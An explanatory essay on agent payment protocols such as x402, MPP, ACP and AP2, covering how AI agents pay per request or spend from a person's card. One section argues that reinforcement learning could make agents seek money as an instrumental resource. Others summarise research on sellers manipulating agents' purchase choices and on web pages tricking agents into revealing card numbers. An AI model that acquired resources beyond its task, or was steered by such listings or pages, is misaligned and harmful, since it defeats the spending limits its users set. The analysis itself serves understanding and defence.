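# Agent Payment Protocols and the Convertibility of Money into Compute and Tools

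## What are agent payment protocols, and what would make money convertible for an agent?

Agent payment protocols are technical standards that let AI agents pay for goods and services over the internet. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402, one of the best known of these protocols, in May 2025 (Fachler, *x402 on Stellar*). The payments company Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain startup that Stripe helped set up, released the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026 (Weiss, 2026, *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*). Agents have difficulty with older payment systems because those systems rely on a person to enter card details, sign in to an account and click to approve, according to *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle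 the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026).

Suppose a user asks an agent how Nvidia's latest guidance compares with what analysts expected. The agent finds part of the answer on free web pages, then comes across You.com, a search company that sells a finance research service for such questions. To use the service, the agent has to make an API call (a request from one program to another for data or a service), and You.com ordinarily bills API calls to an account. So somebody must first open an account, add a payment method and obtain an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to charge. *Agentic Payments*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists the same prerequisites. The x402 white paper also lists passing an identity check, buying credits or a subscription in advance, and keeping the key safe.

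If nobody has done this before the task begins, the agent stops and waits for its user, or uses only the free pages. Fachler says the workflow breaks at that point, but the article promotes a blockchain for these payments, so Fachler has an incentive to overstate the problems with the old method. A user who needs one service every week can set up a key once, so the difficulty arises with sellers that nobody foresaw.

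A payment protocol lets the agent make the same purchase without an account. You.com's *x402*, another developers' guide, describes the steps. The agent's software sends its question without a key. You.com's server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a machine-readable offer: the price ($0.11 for the "deep" version, $0.50 for the "exhaustive" one), the currency, the address to pay and a ten-minute deadline. The agent's wallet, a program that holds the keys to money and can authorise payments from it, signs an authorisation for exactly that price. The software then sends the question again with the signature attached. A facilitator, a service that handles x402 payments on the seller's behalf, checks the signature. You.com does the research, and the facilitator then records the transfer on a blockchain, which completes settlement, the final transfer of the payment from buyer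 to seller. The payment is in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a blockchain token whose issuer intends it to hold the value of a currency, here the US dollar. Paying typically adds a few hundred milliseconds to a job that can take two minutes.

You.com charges the same for finance research with or without an API key. An agent that pays through x402 does lose some protection, because stablecoin transfers are final and can't be charged back. If the service fails after settlement, the agent has to pay again to retry and contact customer support about the first payment. A person also still has to put USDC into the wallet, but doing so covers every seller that takes USDC through x402 on the same blockchain, whereas an API key covers one seller. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, a Cloudflare product announcement by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, explains that companies have charged per API call for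 years, but only to buyers they already knew, and that under x402 the payment replaces the key.

Besides information, an agent might buy compute, which is processing time on servers or AI chips, or inference, which is the running of a trained AI model to get an output. Sellers usually price inference by the amount of text. Fachler reports that Nous Research, an AI developer, already uses x402 to bill for each inference of its Hermes 4 model. An agent might also hire a subagent, another agent that does part of the task. These purchases would increase the agent's capacity to work.

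### A means to almost any end

Money helps a person with almost any aim. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that money is originally no more desirable than a "heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys, and some then come to want it for itself. When people want money for what it buys, it is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to reach other goals. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. These are commonly thought to include acquiring resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines this thesis using decision theory.

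The worry is a practical one for AI agents because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. Suppose a developer trains an agent this way on thousands of tasks in areas such as programming, market research and travel booking, and money helps with nearly all of them. A habit of getting or keeping money would then raise the agent's score on most tasks, and training would strengthen the habit each time. A login for a legal database would help only with the few tasks about law. So if trained agents come to pursue any resource by habit, money is a likely candidate.

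This conjecture could fail in several ways. An agent that gets all its tools free during training learns nothing about paying for them. An agent that receives five dollars at the start of each task and loses the remainder at the end can learn to spend well, but has little reason to learn to want more. An agent is also unlikely to develop a habit of seeking money that buys very little. The argument's plausibility depends a good deal on what kind of money agents have.

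### Convertible and fungible

Money is convertible, as the term is used here, when its holder can exchange it for the goods they need at a known price and low cost. (Economists also use the word for exchange between currencies.) Money is fungible when any dollar can serve any purpose another dollar can. *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices*, a Page One Economics essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines fungibility to mean that every dollar has the same value, wherever it came from and whatever its owner plans to do with it. People often treat dollars differently, as the economist Richard Thaler observed, and mentally separate "rent money" from "fun money."

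Money can be fungible but poorly convertible. Soviet households could use any ruble in place of another, but shortages were so frequent that they also relied on barter, queues and bribes to get what they needed, as Sutela describes in *Monetary System, Soviet*. State enterprises' money was even less convertible. They paid each other by bank transfer, and the state bank allowed only transfers that matched the economic plan, so a factory could not buy more steel just because it had the money. Garvy (1977), in *Money in a Centrally Directed Economy*, explains that planners had to keep spare money from turning into demand for labour and materials that were already scarce. They also kept the enterprises' bank money separate from households' cash, so rubles were not fungible between the two.

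USDC shows the opposite case on a small scale, because balances on different blockchains can be convertible without being fungible with each other. You.com accepts USDC on two blockchains, Base and Solana, and a dollar on either one buys web searches at half a cent each. But a dollar on Base can't be used for an offer that requires payment on Solana unless its owner first moves it there. A user can produce the same result by restricting what an agent may buy. If an agent gets $20 only for data and $20 only for compute, both sums may be easy to spend, but neither can be spent on the other purpose.

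### Five conditions

Whether money can do for an agent what it does for a person depends on five conditions: the range of goods on sale, the cost of exchange, the agent's discretion over spending, whether unspent money carries over to later tasks, and whether the agent can earn. Range and cost determine how convertible the money is. Discretion mainly affects fungibility, since a dollar that can go to only one seller is not interchangeable with a dollar that can go anywhere. Carrying money over and earning it determine whether an agent gains anything from having more than its current task requires.

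What an agent can buy depends on which sellers accept its money. You.com sells web search and finance research through x402, but its tools for fetching page contents and for general research still need an API key. Exa sells only search and page retrieval this way, according to its *Pay with x402*. Sellers of cryptocurrency data have gone further. Under Glassnode's *x402* scheme, which the company labels experimental, an agent can buy any figure in its advanced catalogue for $0.05, while CoinGecko's *Instant Access to Crypto Prices & Market Data with x402* advertises market data at $0.01 a request. Lohe and colleagues expect agents to carry wallets soon and to buy datasets, tools and blocks of compute with no person involved. They sell the infrastructure for this, so their forecast should be treated with some caution. They also expect many sellers to require proof of who the agent is and whom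 it acts for, as well as payment.

The cost of exchange includes fees, delay and the smallest amount a buyer can spend. Lohe and colleagues point out that below a certain price, collecting a payment used to cost more than the payment was worth, which ruled out selling a single search to a stranger. At Exa, the smallest purchase still depends on how the agent pays. An agent with USDC pays $0.007 for an ordinary search, while one that pays by card, through an intermediary called Nevermined, has to buy $7 of Exa credits at a time, enough for a thousand such searches. That is fine for a long project, but an agent that needs one search is left with almost $7 in credits that only Exa will accept. Prices can also differ between two protocols of the same type. You.com charges twice as much for a web search through MPP as through x402.

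How much discretion an agent has over payments depends mostly on the people who deploy it. MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes an agent that shows its user the amount, currency and recipient, and pays only after the user approves. Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes an agent whose wallet pays without human approval. Such a wallet may still have a spending limit in its software. Because both agents use x402, a count of x402 payments is weak evidence of how many agents are free to choose what they buy.

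USDC that an agent has not spent stays in the wallet, and nothing in You.com's payment procedure makes it expire, though the operator may empty the wallet or open a new one after every task. An agent that loses any unspent budget is in a similar position to Soviet enterprises. Money was useless to them as a store of value, according to Sutela, and they tended to convert spare balances into inventory, according to Garvy. For such an agent, any purchase that might raise its score even slightly is better than leaving the money unspent, unless the score itself rewards a low bill. If the balance carries over, the agent can save a dollar on an easy task and spend it on help with a hard one.

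Being able to earn money would change an agent's situation the most. Without earnings, it has only an allowance, and the legitimate way to get more is to ask whoever funds its wallet. If it could sell its work, it could buy compute with the proceeds and use that compute to do more work to sell. If Fachler is right, closing this loop between earning and spending was part of Coinbase's premise for x402 from the start. Selling is technically easy, since a seller needs little more than standard server software and an address that can receive payments, but the agent would still have to find customers.

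### Two families of protocol

The protocols fall into two families. In the first, which includes x402 and MPP, the agent pays for each web request as it makes it, as in the You.com example. Both protocols follow much the same sequence of request, price, payment and second request, though MPP takes cards and other means of payment as well as stablecoins. In the second family, a person lets the agent spend from an existing card or account, within limits. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used mathematical models to look for security flaws, describes two examples. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets an agent check out at an online shop with a payment token that is limited to a set amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, and that expires. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed "mandates", which record what the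 user has authorised the agent to buy and on what terms.

Jiang and colleagues divide a purchase into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. The per-request protocols mainly cover payment and the release of goods that follows it, and deal much less with how the user authorised the agent. AP2 and ACP's tokens mainly deal with that authorisation. Engineers at Stripe's session *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* drew a similar distinction between checkout and machine payment protocols.

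The families overlap in the kind of money they use. MPP accepts cards, Google has built x402 into AP2, and Nevermined describes its card purchases of Exa credits as an x402 scheme. Where the spending limits are set distinguishes the families better. An agent with a funded x402 wallet can spend up to its balance with any seller who accepts the token, unless its operator has added restrictions. An ACP token carries its own restrictions, which let only one merchant collect the money during one checkout session, so that money is hardly fungible.

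## How does software pay for a single web request?

x402 and MPP both depend on a status code that went almost unused for about three decades. When a program requests something over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, the server's reply begins with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a missing page. The designers of HTTP reserved 402, "Payment Required", but nobody standardised how the payment would work, as Ryan, Moxey and colleagues explain in *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (2026), the core specification of MPP. A trade association's news article, BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*, gives two reasons. Card minimums ruled out purchases below a dollar, and advertising paid for websites instead.

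Companies tried to make tiny payments work in the 1990s. DigiCash issued electronic cash for spending online, and Digital Equipment Corporation designed a system called Millicent for prices below a cent. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998, and Millicent never caught on. The computer scientist Nick Szabo attributed such failures to the effort of deciding what to buy, much more than to technology. A buyer has to think about whether an article is worth two cents, and this "mental transaction cost" can exceed the price even if the payment itself is free. The writer Clay Shirky made a similar case against micropayments in 2000. If they were right, cheaper payments alone would not have helped people much.

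Lightning Labs, which makes software for the Lightning Network, found a use for the code in 2020 with a protocol now known as L402. Lightning carries small bitcoin payments quickly by keeping most of them off the blockchain. An L402 server replies to an unpaid request with an invoice and a macaroon, a kind of access pass. When the buyer's software pays the invoice, it receives a secret number that proves the payment. It then repeats the request with the macaroon and the number attached, and the server checks that the two belong together. The same pass can cover later requests. According to Lightning Labs' *Machine Payments Protocol*, L402 works only with Lightning, so the buyer has to hold bitcoin, whose dollar value keeps changing.

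### The steps of an x402 payment

x402 follows the same pattern with stablecoins, as in the You.com purchase described earlier. The seller's offer travels in a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED. (A header is a labelled line of data that travels with a request or reply, apart from its main content.) In the x402 specification's example, a seller of market data asks for 10000 units of USDC. Each dollar contains a million units, so the price is one cent.

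The agent's wallet then signs a transfer authorisation under EIP-3009, an Ethereum standard that lets a token holder approve a transfer that somebody else submits to the blockchain. The signature covers the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a random number. Because the recipient and amount are signed, nobody who handles the authorisation can redirect the money or take more. The random number works only once, which stops anyone from collecting the same payment twice. The agent sends the authorisation with its second request, in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.

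Before any money moves, the facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds enough USDC, the amount covers the price, the authorisation is in date and its details match the offer. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. It then settles the payment by broadcasting the transfer to the blockchain. The server returns the data with a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header, which contains the transaction's identifier and acts as a receipt.

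Blockchains charge a network fee, called gas, to whoever submits a transaction. In an x402 payment, the facilitator normally submits the transaction and pays the gas, so the buyer doesn't need to hold the currency in which gas is charged. On Base, for example, an agent that submitted its own transfers would need ether for gas as well as USDC. The facilitator also pays the fee on Solana, where the specification caps the fee rate so that a buyer can't run up the facilitator's costs.

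A seller can do the facilitator's job itself, but sellers rely heavily on a few providers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that one operator relayed payments for 195 of the 263 active sellers they identified on Base. If that operator failed, an agent could not buy from most of those sellers, however much money it had.

### Version 2 and batch settlement

*Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) describes the protocol's first major revision, released in December 2025. According to Coinbase's developer documentation, version 1 put the price in the body of the reply and the payment in a header named X-PAYMENT. Version 2 moved all the payment data into headers. It also introduced a common way to name networks and currencies, so the same message format can describe a payment on another blockchain or, in principle, by card or bank transfer.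 Sellers can recognise a returning wallet and let it reuse what it has already bought, and facilitators can automatically index what sellers offer and at what price.

Each purchase still led to its own blockchain transaction, so an agent's thousands of tiny purchases would incur thousands of transaction fees. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, May 2026) announced a way to avoid this. The buyer first deposits money in escrow, where the seller can claim it only with the buyer's signature. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for the total owed so far. If every request costs one cent, the third voucher is for three cents, and the seller needs to keep only that one. Checking a voucher doesn't require a blockchain transaction, so the seller can answer at once and collect later.

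According to x402's developers' guide, *Batch Settlement*, a buyer's software by default deposits five times the maximum price of one request, or five cents for a one-cent request. In the guide's sample code, the seller claims vouchers every minute, from up to 100 buyers in one transaction, and returns idle deposits about once an hour. A buyer can also withdraw its deposit, but only after a delay (a day in the sample), which gives the seller time to claim what it is owed. The seller may charge less than the maximum if a request needs less work. For single requests, x402 has a separate scheme, "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use.

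While an agent's money is on deposit with one seller, the agent can't spend it with another. If an agent with $20 deposits $1 with each of twenty sellers, it can't buy anything from a twenty-first until one of them returns some money, even if it has spent only a few cents in total. The default deposits are small enough that this would rarely matter for one-cent services, but an agent that buys expensive inference from several sellers could have a large part of its budget on deposit.

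### MPP and its sessions

MPP follows the same sequence but uses HTTP's existing login headers. The seller's terms, called a "challenge", arrive in the WWW-Authenticate header, with an identifier, a payment method, the type of charge and the details needed to pay. The buyer's software puts its proof of payment, or a signed authorisation to pay, in the Authorization header. The receipt usually comes back in a new header, Payment-Receipt. When a seller also requires a login, the buyer can put the payment in a separate Payment-Authorization header.

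The core specification doesn't require a particular kind of money. MPP's *Protocol overview* lists two payment methods in production, stablecoins on the Tempo blockchain and cards through Stripe. According to The Paypers' *Paradigm, Stripe roll out AI agent payment protocol with Visa*, Visa has written an extension for cards on its own network, and the payments company Lightspark has written one for bitcoin over Lightning. A server can offer several methods and let the buyer choose. Who pays the network fee depends on the method. For payments on Tempo, a seller can arrange for Stripe to cover it.

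A server can also offer three types of charge: a single payment, a recurring subscription or a session, in which one authorised limit covers many small charges. MPP's developer guide *Sessions* gives the example of an agent that deposits $10 in a stablecoin and sends a question to a model. The seller charges $0.000025 for each token of the answer (a piece of text, often part of a word), so the deposit would cover 400,000 tokens. As the answer arrives, the agent's software signs vouchers for the rising total, as in x402's batch settlement. If the deposit runs low, the software can add to it without interrupting the answer. At the end, the seller collects what it is owed and the rest goes back to the agent.

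Sessions suit purchases whose total cost nobody knows in advance. The older alternatives are to bill the customer afterwards, which exposes the seller to non-payment, or to sell prepaid credits, which the customer may never use up. A session returns the unused money, but it doesn't close automatically. Unless the agent's software closes it, the deposit stays locked until the session expires or the seller closes it. MPP's *An improved sessions experience* reports that opening a session on Tempo now takes up to 72% fewer network resources. Over Lightning, according to MPP's *Lightning session*, the buyer pays the deposit in advance and then uses the proof of payment as a pass, much like L402 with a refund.

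### How the two compare and who runs them

| | x402 | MPP |
|---|---|---|
| Header with the seller's terms | PAYMENT-REQUIRED | WWW-Authenticate: Payment |
| Header with the buyer's payment | PAYMENT-SIGNATURE | Authorization: Payment |
| Header with the receipt | PAYMENT-RESPONSE | Payment-Receipt |
| Money in use | Almost entirely USDC | Stablecoins and cards, with bitcoin extensions |
| Many small charges | Batch settlement | Sessions |

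The protocols have grown more alike. MPP launched with a choice of payment methods, and x402's format can now describe cards and bank transfers too. Which sellers an agent can reach matters more to it than this difference in payment methods. MPP's documentation calls the two protocols complementary, and Cloudflare says software built for MPP can also buy from x402 sellers without modification. An agent using such software could therefore buy from both groups of sellers, provided it holds a currency the seller accepts.

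x402 now belongs to the x402 Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on July 14 that the new foundation was operating, with 40 members. They include Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa and Mastercard, and also Stripe, the co-author of MPP. Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* gives April 2 as the date on which it finished handing the protocol over, whereas the Linux Foundation announced the completed handover in July. Members control funding and business matters, but anyone may contribute to the technical work, according to Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*.

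Tempo Labs and Stripe, the companies that wrote MPP, still largely control it. Three of the specification's authors work at Tempo Labs and two at Stripe. They have submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for HTTP. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no IETF group has yet taken this one up. The September 2026 version will expire in March 2027 unless it is renewed. MPP is not yet on the IETF's standards track, though its authors intend it to be and Cloudflare describes it as already there.

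### Why card fees rule out small purchases

A common rate for online card payments in the United States is 2.9% of the price plus $0.30, which the seller pays. A one-cent purchase would cost the seller just over 30 cents in fees, about thirty times the price. At $0.31 the fee is nearly the whole price, and at $100 it is $3.20, or 3.2%. The fee falls below 5% only for prices above about $14.

Card fees explain why card payments for agents have minimums or cover bundles of requests. Stripe's *MPP* guide sets a minimum of $0.50 by card and $0.01 in USDC. At the common rate, the fee would still take 63% of a $0.50 card purchase. On a single $0.007 search, it would be about 43 times the price. Exa's $7 bundle of search credits is more practical, with a fee of about $0.50, or 7%.

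Stablecoin payments avoid the fixed 30 cents but still cost something. An executive at Circle, the company that issues USDC, puts the cost of an x402 payment at a fraction of a cent. If it were a tenth of a cent, it would add 10% to a one-cent purchase and 100% to a $0.001 purchase. If a batch of a thousand $0.001 purchases incurred that cost only once, it would add 0.1% to each. Circle runs a service that collects many x402 authorisations and pays gas once per batch.

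### Do agents have a decision cost?

Szabo's objection still applies to agents. Software doesn't get tired of deciding, but an agent decides by running a model, and inference costs money. MPP's sessions guide uses an example price of $25 per million tokens, and the later announcement about sessions uses $10. AI developers have charged similar prices for the output of strong models.

Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, about 150 words, to decide whether to buy something. At $25 per million tokens, this costs half a cent, five times as much as a $0.001 purchase. At $10 per million, it costs twice as much. The decision costs less than the purchase only if the price is under $5 per million. These figures exclude the text the model reads before deciding, which usually costs less per token but can be much longer.

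Deciding whether to buy costs an agent less than it costs a person, whose five seconds of attention cost about 2.8 cents at $20 an hour. But the agent's decision can easily cost more than the purchase itself. This problem mostly disappears for larger purchases. The same half-cent of reasoning adds less than 5% to the cost of You.com's $0.11 finance research.

Agents can also make one decision cover many purchases. An MPP client can sign vouchers automatically up to a maximum deposit, with no further inference. If the agent spends half a cent deciding to open a session and then makes a thousand purchases of $0.001, the decision adds 0.5% to the bill. People can do this too, for instance by subscribing, but a program can apply a much more detailed rule to every purchase at almost no cost.

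However, a rule may approve purchases that aren't worth making. MPP's documentation requires the buyer's software to check that the recipient, currency and expiry time are as expected, and that the amount is reasonable for what it is buying. Ordinary code can handle the first three checks. The fourth depends on how much the result would help with the task, and the seller's description is a poor guide to that. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that a seller who wrote its listing to appeal to AI models could win up to 71.8% of agents' selections in tests. Agents therefore do have a decision cost, which they can reduce to almost nothing per purchase only by giving less thought to each one.

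### Free service and lost payments

Li et al. and Ling et al. both found that x402 buyers can sometimes get service without paying. Much of the problem is that a web server can reply within milliseconds, while a blockchain transfer takes longer to become final. A seller that delivers before the transfer is final may never receive the money. In tests with an honest facilitator, Li et al. found that up to 5.18% of payments failed after the seller had delivered.

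A second weakness is that a seller's server may honour the same payment more than once, even though the blockchain lets it go through only once. Li and colleagues obtained 248 responses from one live service with a single payment. Ling and colleagues sent batches of simultaneous requests through Coinbase's official facilitator, and in 6% of rounds their own test shop delivered twice for one payment. They also found that the signature covers the price and the seller but not the item, so a buyer can sometimes use a payment for one item to get another at the same price. None of the four official Coinbase software kits they examined had a sound check against this.

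Sellers that charge for actual use can lose more, because they do the work before they know the price. In one test of an AI service, Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests at once from a wallet that had authorised far too little money to cover them. The service answered all 50 but collected payment for only four, losing almost 98% of the value it delivered.

The opposite failure, in which a buyer pays and gets nothing, can happen when a third party sees the signed authorisation on its way to the seller and submits the transfer first. The money still goes to the seller, because the signature fixes the recipient, but the facilitator's attempt then fails and the seller's server treats the request as unpaid. An agent that automatically signs a new payment in response would pay twice. MPP's software tries to prevent the second payment on Tempo by returning a different error code, 403, when someone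 has already used a payment.

Li and colleagues propose that sellers record each payment and the item it buys before delivering, wait for the transfer to become final, and stop web caches from storing paid responses. Ling and colleagues propose that the buyer's signature also cover the exact request, so that nobody can use it for another one. MPP's rules already require proofs of payment to work only once and forbid shared caches from storing paid responses that carry a receipt. Such rules help only if sellers' software follows them. Both groups reported the flaws they found to the companies concerned, so some may already be fixed.

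Inference has a pricing problem that better software can't remove. Many models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and the seller bears the cost of both. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can suit both sides. If the hidden text can be up to Θ times as long as the visible text, the cost of producing the same answer can vary by a factor of 1 + Θ. The best compromise price is still wrong by a factor of √(1 + Θ) in the extreme cases. If the hidden text can be eight times as long, for example, a buyer whose question needs no hidden reasoning pays three times what it costs to answer at the compromise price, while the most demanding question brings the seller only a third of its cost. Most of the AI services that Ling and colleagues examined charge a fixed price, with a median of one cent. An agent then knows what it will pay, as convertibility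 requires, but the seller has to absorb the cost of demanding requests.

Most of these losses fall on sellers, but the remedies can also delay buyers. For purchases below $1 on Base, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks, which takes about six seconds. For purchases above $10, they recommend at least twelve blocks, or about 24 seconds. The wait would matter little for a two-minute research job, but an agent that makes a hundred quick searches in sequence would spend an extra ten minutes waiting.

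## How does an agent spend from a person's card or account?

An agent with a card can buy from far more sellers than one with a stablecoin wallet. But an agent that knows the card number could spend up to the owner's credit limit at any shop, and a malicious web page might trick it into revealing the number. Card networks and AI companies therefore give the agent more limited access, usually through a payment token that stands in for the card. This kind of token is unrelated to blockchain tokens and to the pieces of text that models read. The schemes differ mainly in how much they restrict the token and in what proof there is that the user agreed to the purchase.

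### Shared payment tokens

OpenAI and Stripe introduced ACP, their protocol for online checkouts, in September 2025 along with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT. Suppose a user chose a $60 lamp there and confirmed the order with a saved card. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, the company that handles its card payments, with an "allowance" that permits a single payment of up to $60 to that shop in that checkout session. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop. OpenAI said at the launch that the shop can still decline the order. If it accepts, it charges the token through its processor and ships the lamp.

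OpenAI signs its request to the processor without any signature from the user. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the maximum charge from what the user selected on screen. The shop therefore has to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the user confirmed the order.

Stripe's shared payment token was the first product to follow this specification. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the business that runs the agent asks Stripe for a token that only one seller can use. The token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the business can revoke it at any time. The seller sees the card's brand and last four digits, and sometimes Stripe's estimates of how likely it is that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it, even though software is expected to make these purchases.

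These tokens can be less restrictive than ACP requires. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* includes an option to reuse the payment method while the customer is present, and a preview version of Stripe's software library lets a token's spending limit reset at regular intervals. A token that resets monthly would work like a monthly allowance at one seller. The Paypers' *Affirm expands Stripe partnership for agentic commerce payments* (2026) describes how a shopper can also back a token with a loan from Affirm. The shopper has to pass a credit check and choose a repayment plan first, so the agent can't borrow on its own.

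### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). The company said the first version wasn't flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly had trouble signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate and handling baskets of several items. Only about a dozen Shopify merchants ever used the feature, according to Eco, a stablecoin company.

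The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) outlasted it. ACP's latest stable version dates from April 17, 2026, and other payment processors, including Adyen, now support its payment tokens. According to ACP's official site, any agent can use a checkout that follows the protocol, but each shop decides which agents and orders to accept.

OpenAI tried again on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, which works inside its personal agents, called dots. A user adds a card once, then reviews the items and total for each purchase and approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Visa, Mastercard or American Express then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. Because the substitute works in ordinary checkouts, shops don't need to adopt a new protocol, but they may have to adjust their security. Help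 Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that websites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases.

ChatGPT Wallet is open only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's Codex coding agents could eventually buy inference and API access this way. For now they can't, because the wallet doesn't work in standalone Codex, according to Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*.

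### A purchase through AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its mandates provide signed proof of consent, which ACP's tokens lack. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying a $199 pair of limited-edition sneakers while its user is away.

Before the user leaves, the agent drafts two "open mandates", which set out what it may do. The Checkout Mandate specifies the shoe, the quantity and the shop. The Payment Mandate allows a charge of up to $200 to that shop and refers to the Checkout Mandate. The agent sends both to a "trusted surface", a program without a language model, such as a banking app. It shows the user the terms, confirms the user's identity with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs both mandates with the user's key. The mandates expire after an hour, and only the agent whose key they contain can use them.

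The agent then shops alone. The shop prepares and signs a cart, committing itself to the $199 price and a 30-day return period. The agent makes two "closed mandates" for that exact cart and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the wallet or bank that holds the user's card details. The credential provider checks that $199 is within the limit and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the shop along with the Checkout Mandates. The shop checks that the cart matches what the user allowed, then asks its payment processor to charge the card. The processor checks the Payment Mandates again, and both the shop and the processor sign receipts.

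Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate behind it and of the shop's cart. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents. Any change to the document changes the code, so nobody can swap in a different cart later without detection. The shop doesn't need to see the $200 limit, which helps the user because a shop that knew the limit might raise its price to match.

AP2 requires a person to confirm at least once per task. If the user is present at checkout, they approve the finished cart and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly. If the user is away, they approve the limits in advance. A shop can still ask the user to return if it isn't sure it can meet the request, and a credential provider can do the same if it can't check one of the limits. The bank that issued the card may also require its own check.

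Under AP2, the "user's signature" can come from the user's own key or from the company that provides the agent. The company can sign for the user once its app has collected the user's consent. In a dispute, a mandate the company signed would prove only that the company vouched for the user, much as OpenAI does under ACP.

A user can also give an agent much more freedom than in the sneaker example. Mandates can list several shops and products, allow repeated payments and set a total budget. All these limits are optional, but version 0.2 does not clearly let a user grant an agent $1,000 for anything at any shop. An open Payment Mandate has to refer to a Checkout Mandate, and a Checkout Mandate that lists goods can't cover several separate orders. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves out any way for one shopping agent to pass a mandate to another, so an agent can't use AP2 to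 give a subagent part of its budget. The documentation defines the cap on a single payment in cents but gives its example budget in dollars, so a programmer who confuses the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

Google released AP2 version 0.2, the first to support payments while the user is absent, on the day it announced it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the contribution on April 28. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now working on the payment specifications. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the donation should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. AP2 is still a starting point for a standard, and Google's sample agents use simulated payment providers.

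### Visa, Mastercard and virtual cards

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released with Cloudflare in October 2025, is meant to help shops tell a customer's agent from a bot that is testing stolen cards. Visa vets agents and lists their public keys. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's list. The signature applies only to that website, shows whether the agent is browsing or buying, and expires within minutes. Any spending limits are attached to the separate payment token, not to the signature.

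Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025 and planned to enable it for all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season. Mastercard registers the agent and issues an "agentic token" that links the user's card to that agent, so another program can't use the token. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof record of what the user authorised, which Mastercard contributed to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how to record that consent as evidence.

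Virtual cards require the least from sellers because a shop can accept one like any other card. A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payments company creates for limited use. Stripe's wallet, Link, can create one for an agent. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for AI agent payments* (2026), the user gives the agent access to Link. To buy something, the agent sends a spend request with an explanation. If the user approves, the agent receives a one-time card number or a shared payment token. A virtual card can limit the amount spent, but it is a poor way to control what the agent buys because the card issuer usually sees the shop and the total, not the items.

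| Credential | Amount | Seller | Goods | Expiry | When a person confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP payment token | Maximum | One | One checkout session | Yes | Before the order |
| Stripe shared payment token | Maximum | One | Optional link to a cart | Yes | Up to the business that runs the agent |
| AP2, user present | Exact | One | Exact cart | Optional | At checkout |
| AP2, user away | Optional cap or budget | Optional list | Optional list | Recommended | Before the agent shops, and again if a shop or credential provider asks |
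| ChatGPT Wallet card number | Total the user approves | Shop the user approves | Items the user approves | Yes | Every purchase |
| Link virtual card | Issuer's spending controls | Depends on the controls | None | One use | Every spend request |
| Visa Trusted Agent signature | None | One website | None | Minutes | Outside the protocol |
| Mastercard agentic token | Depends on the user's permission | Depends on the permission | Depends on the permission | Depends on the permission | When the user gives permission |

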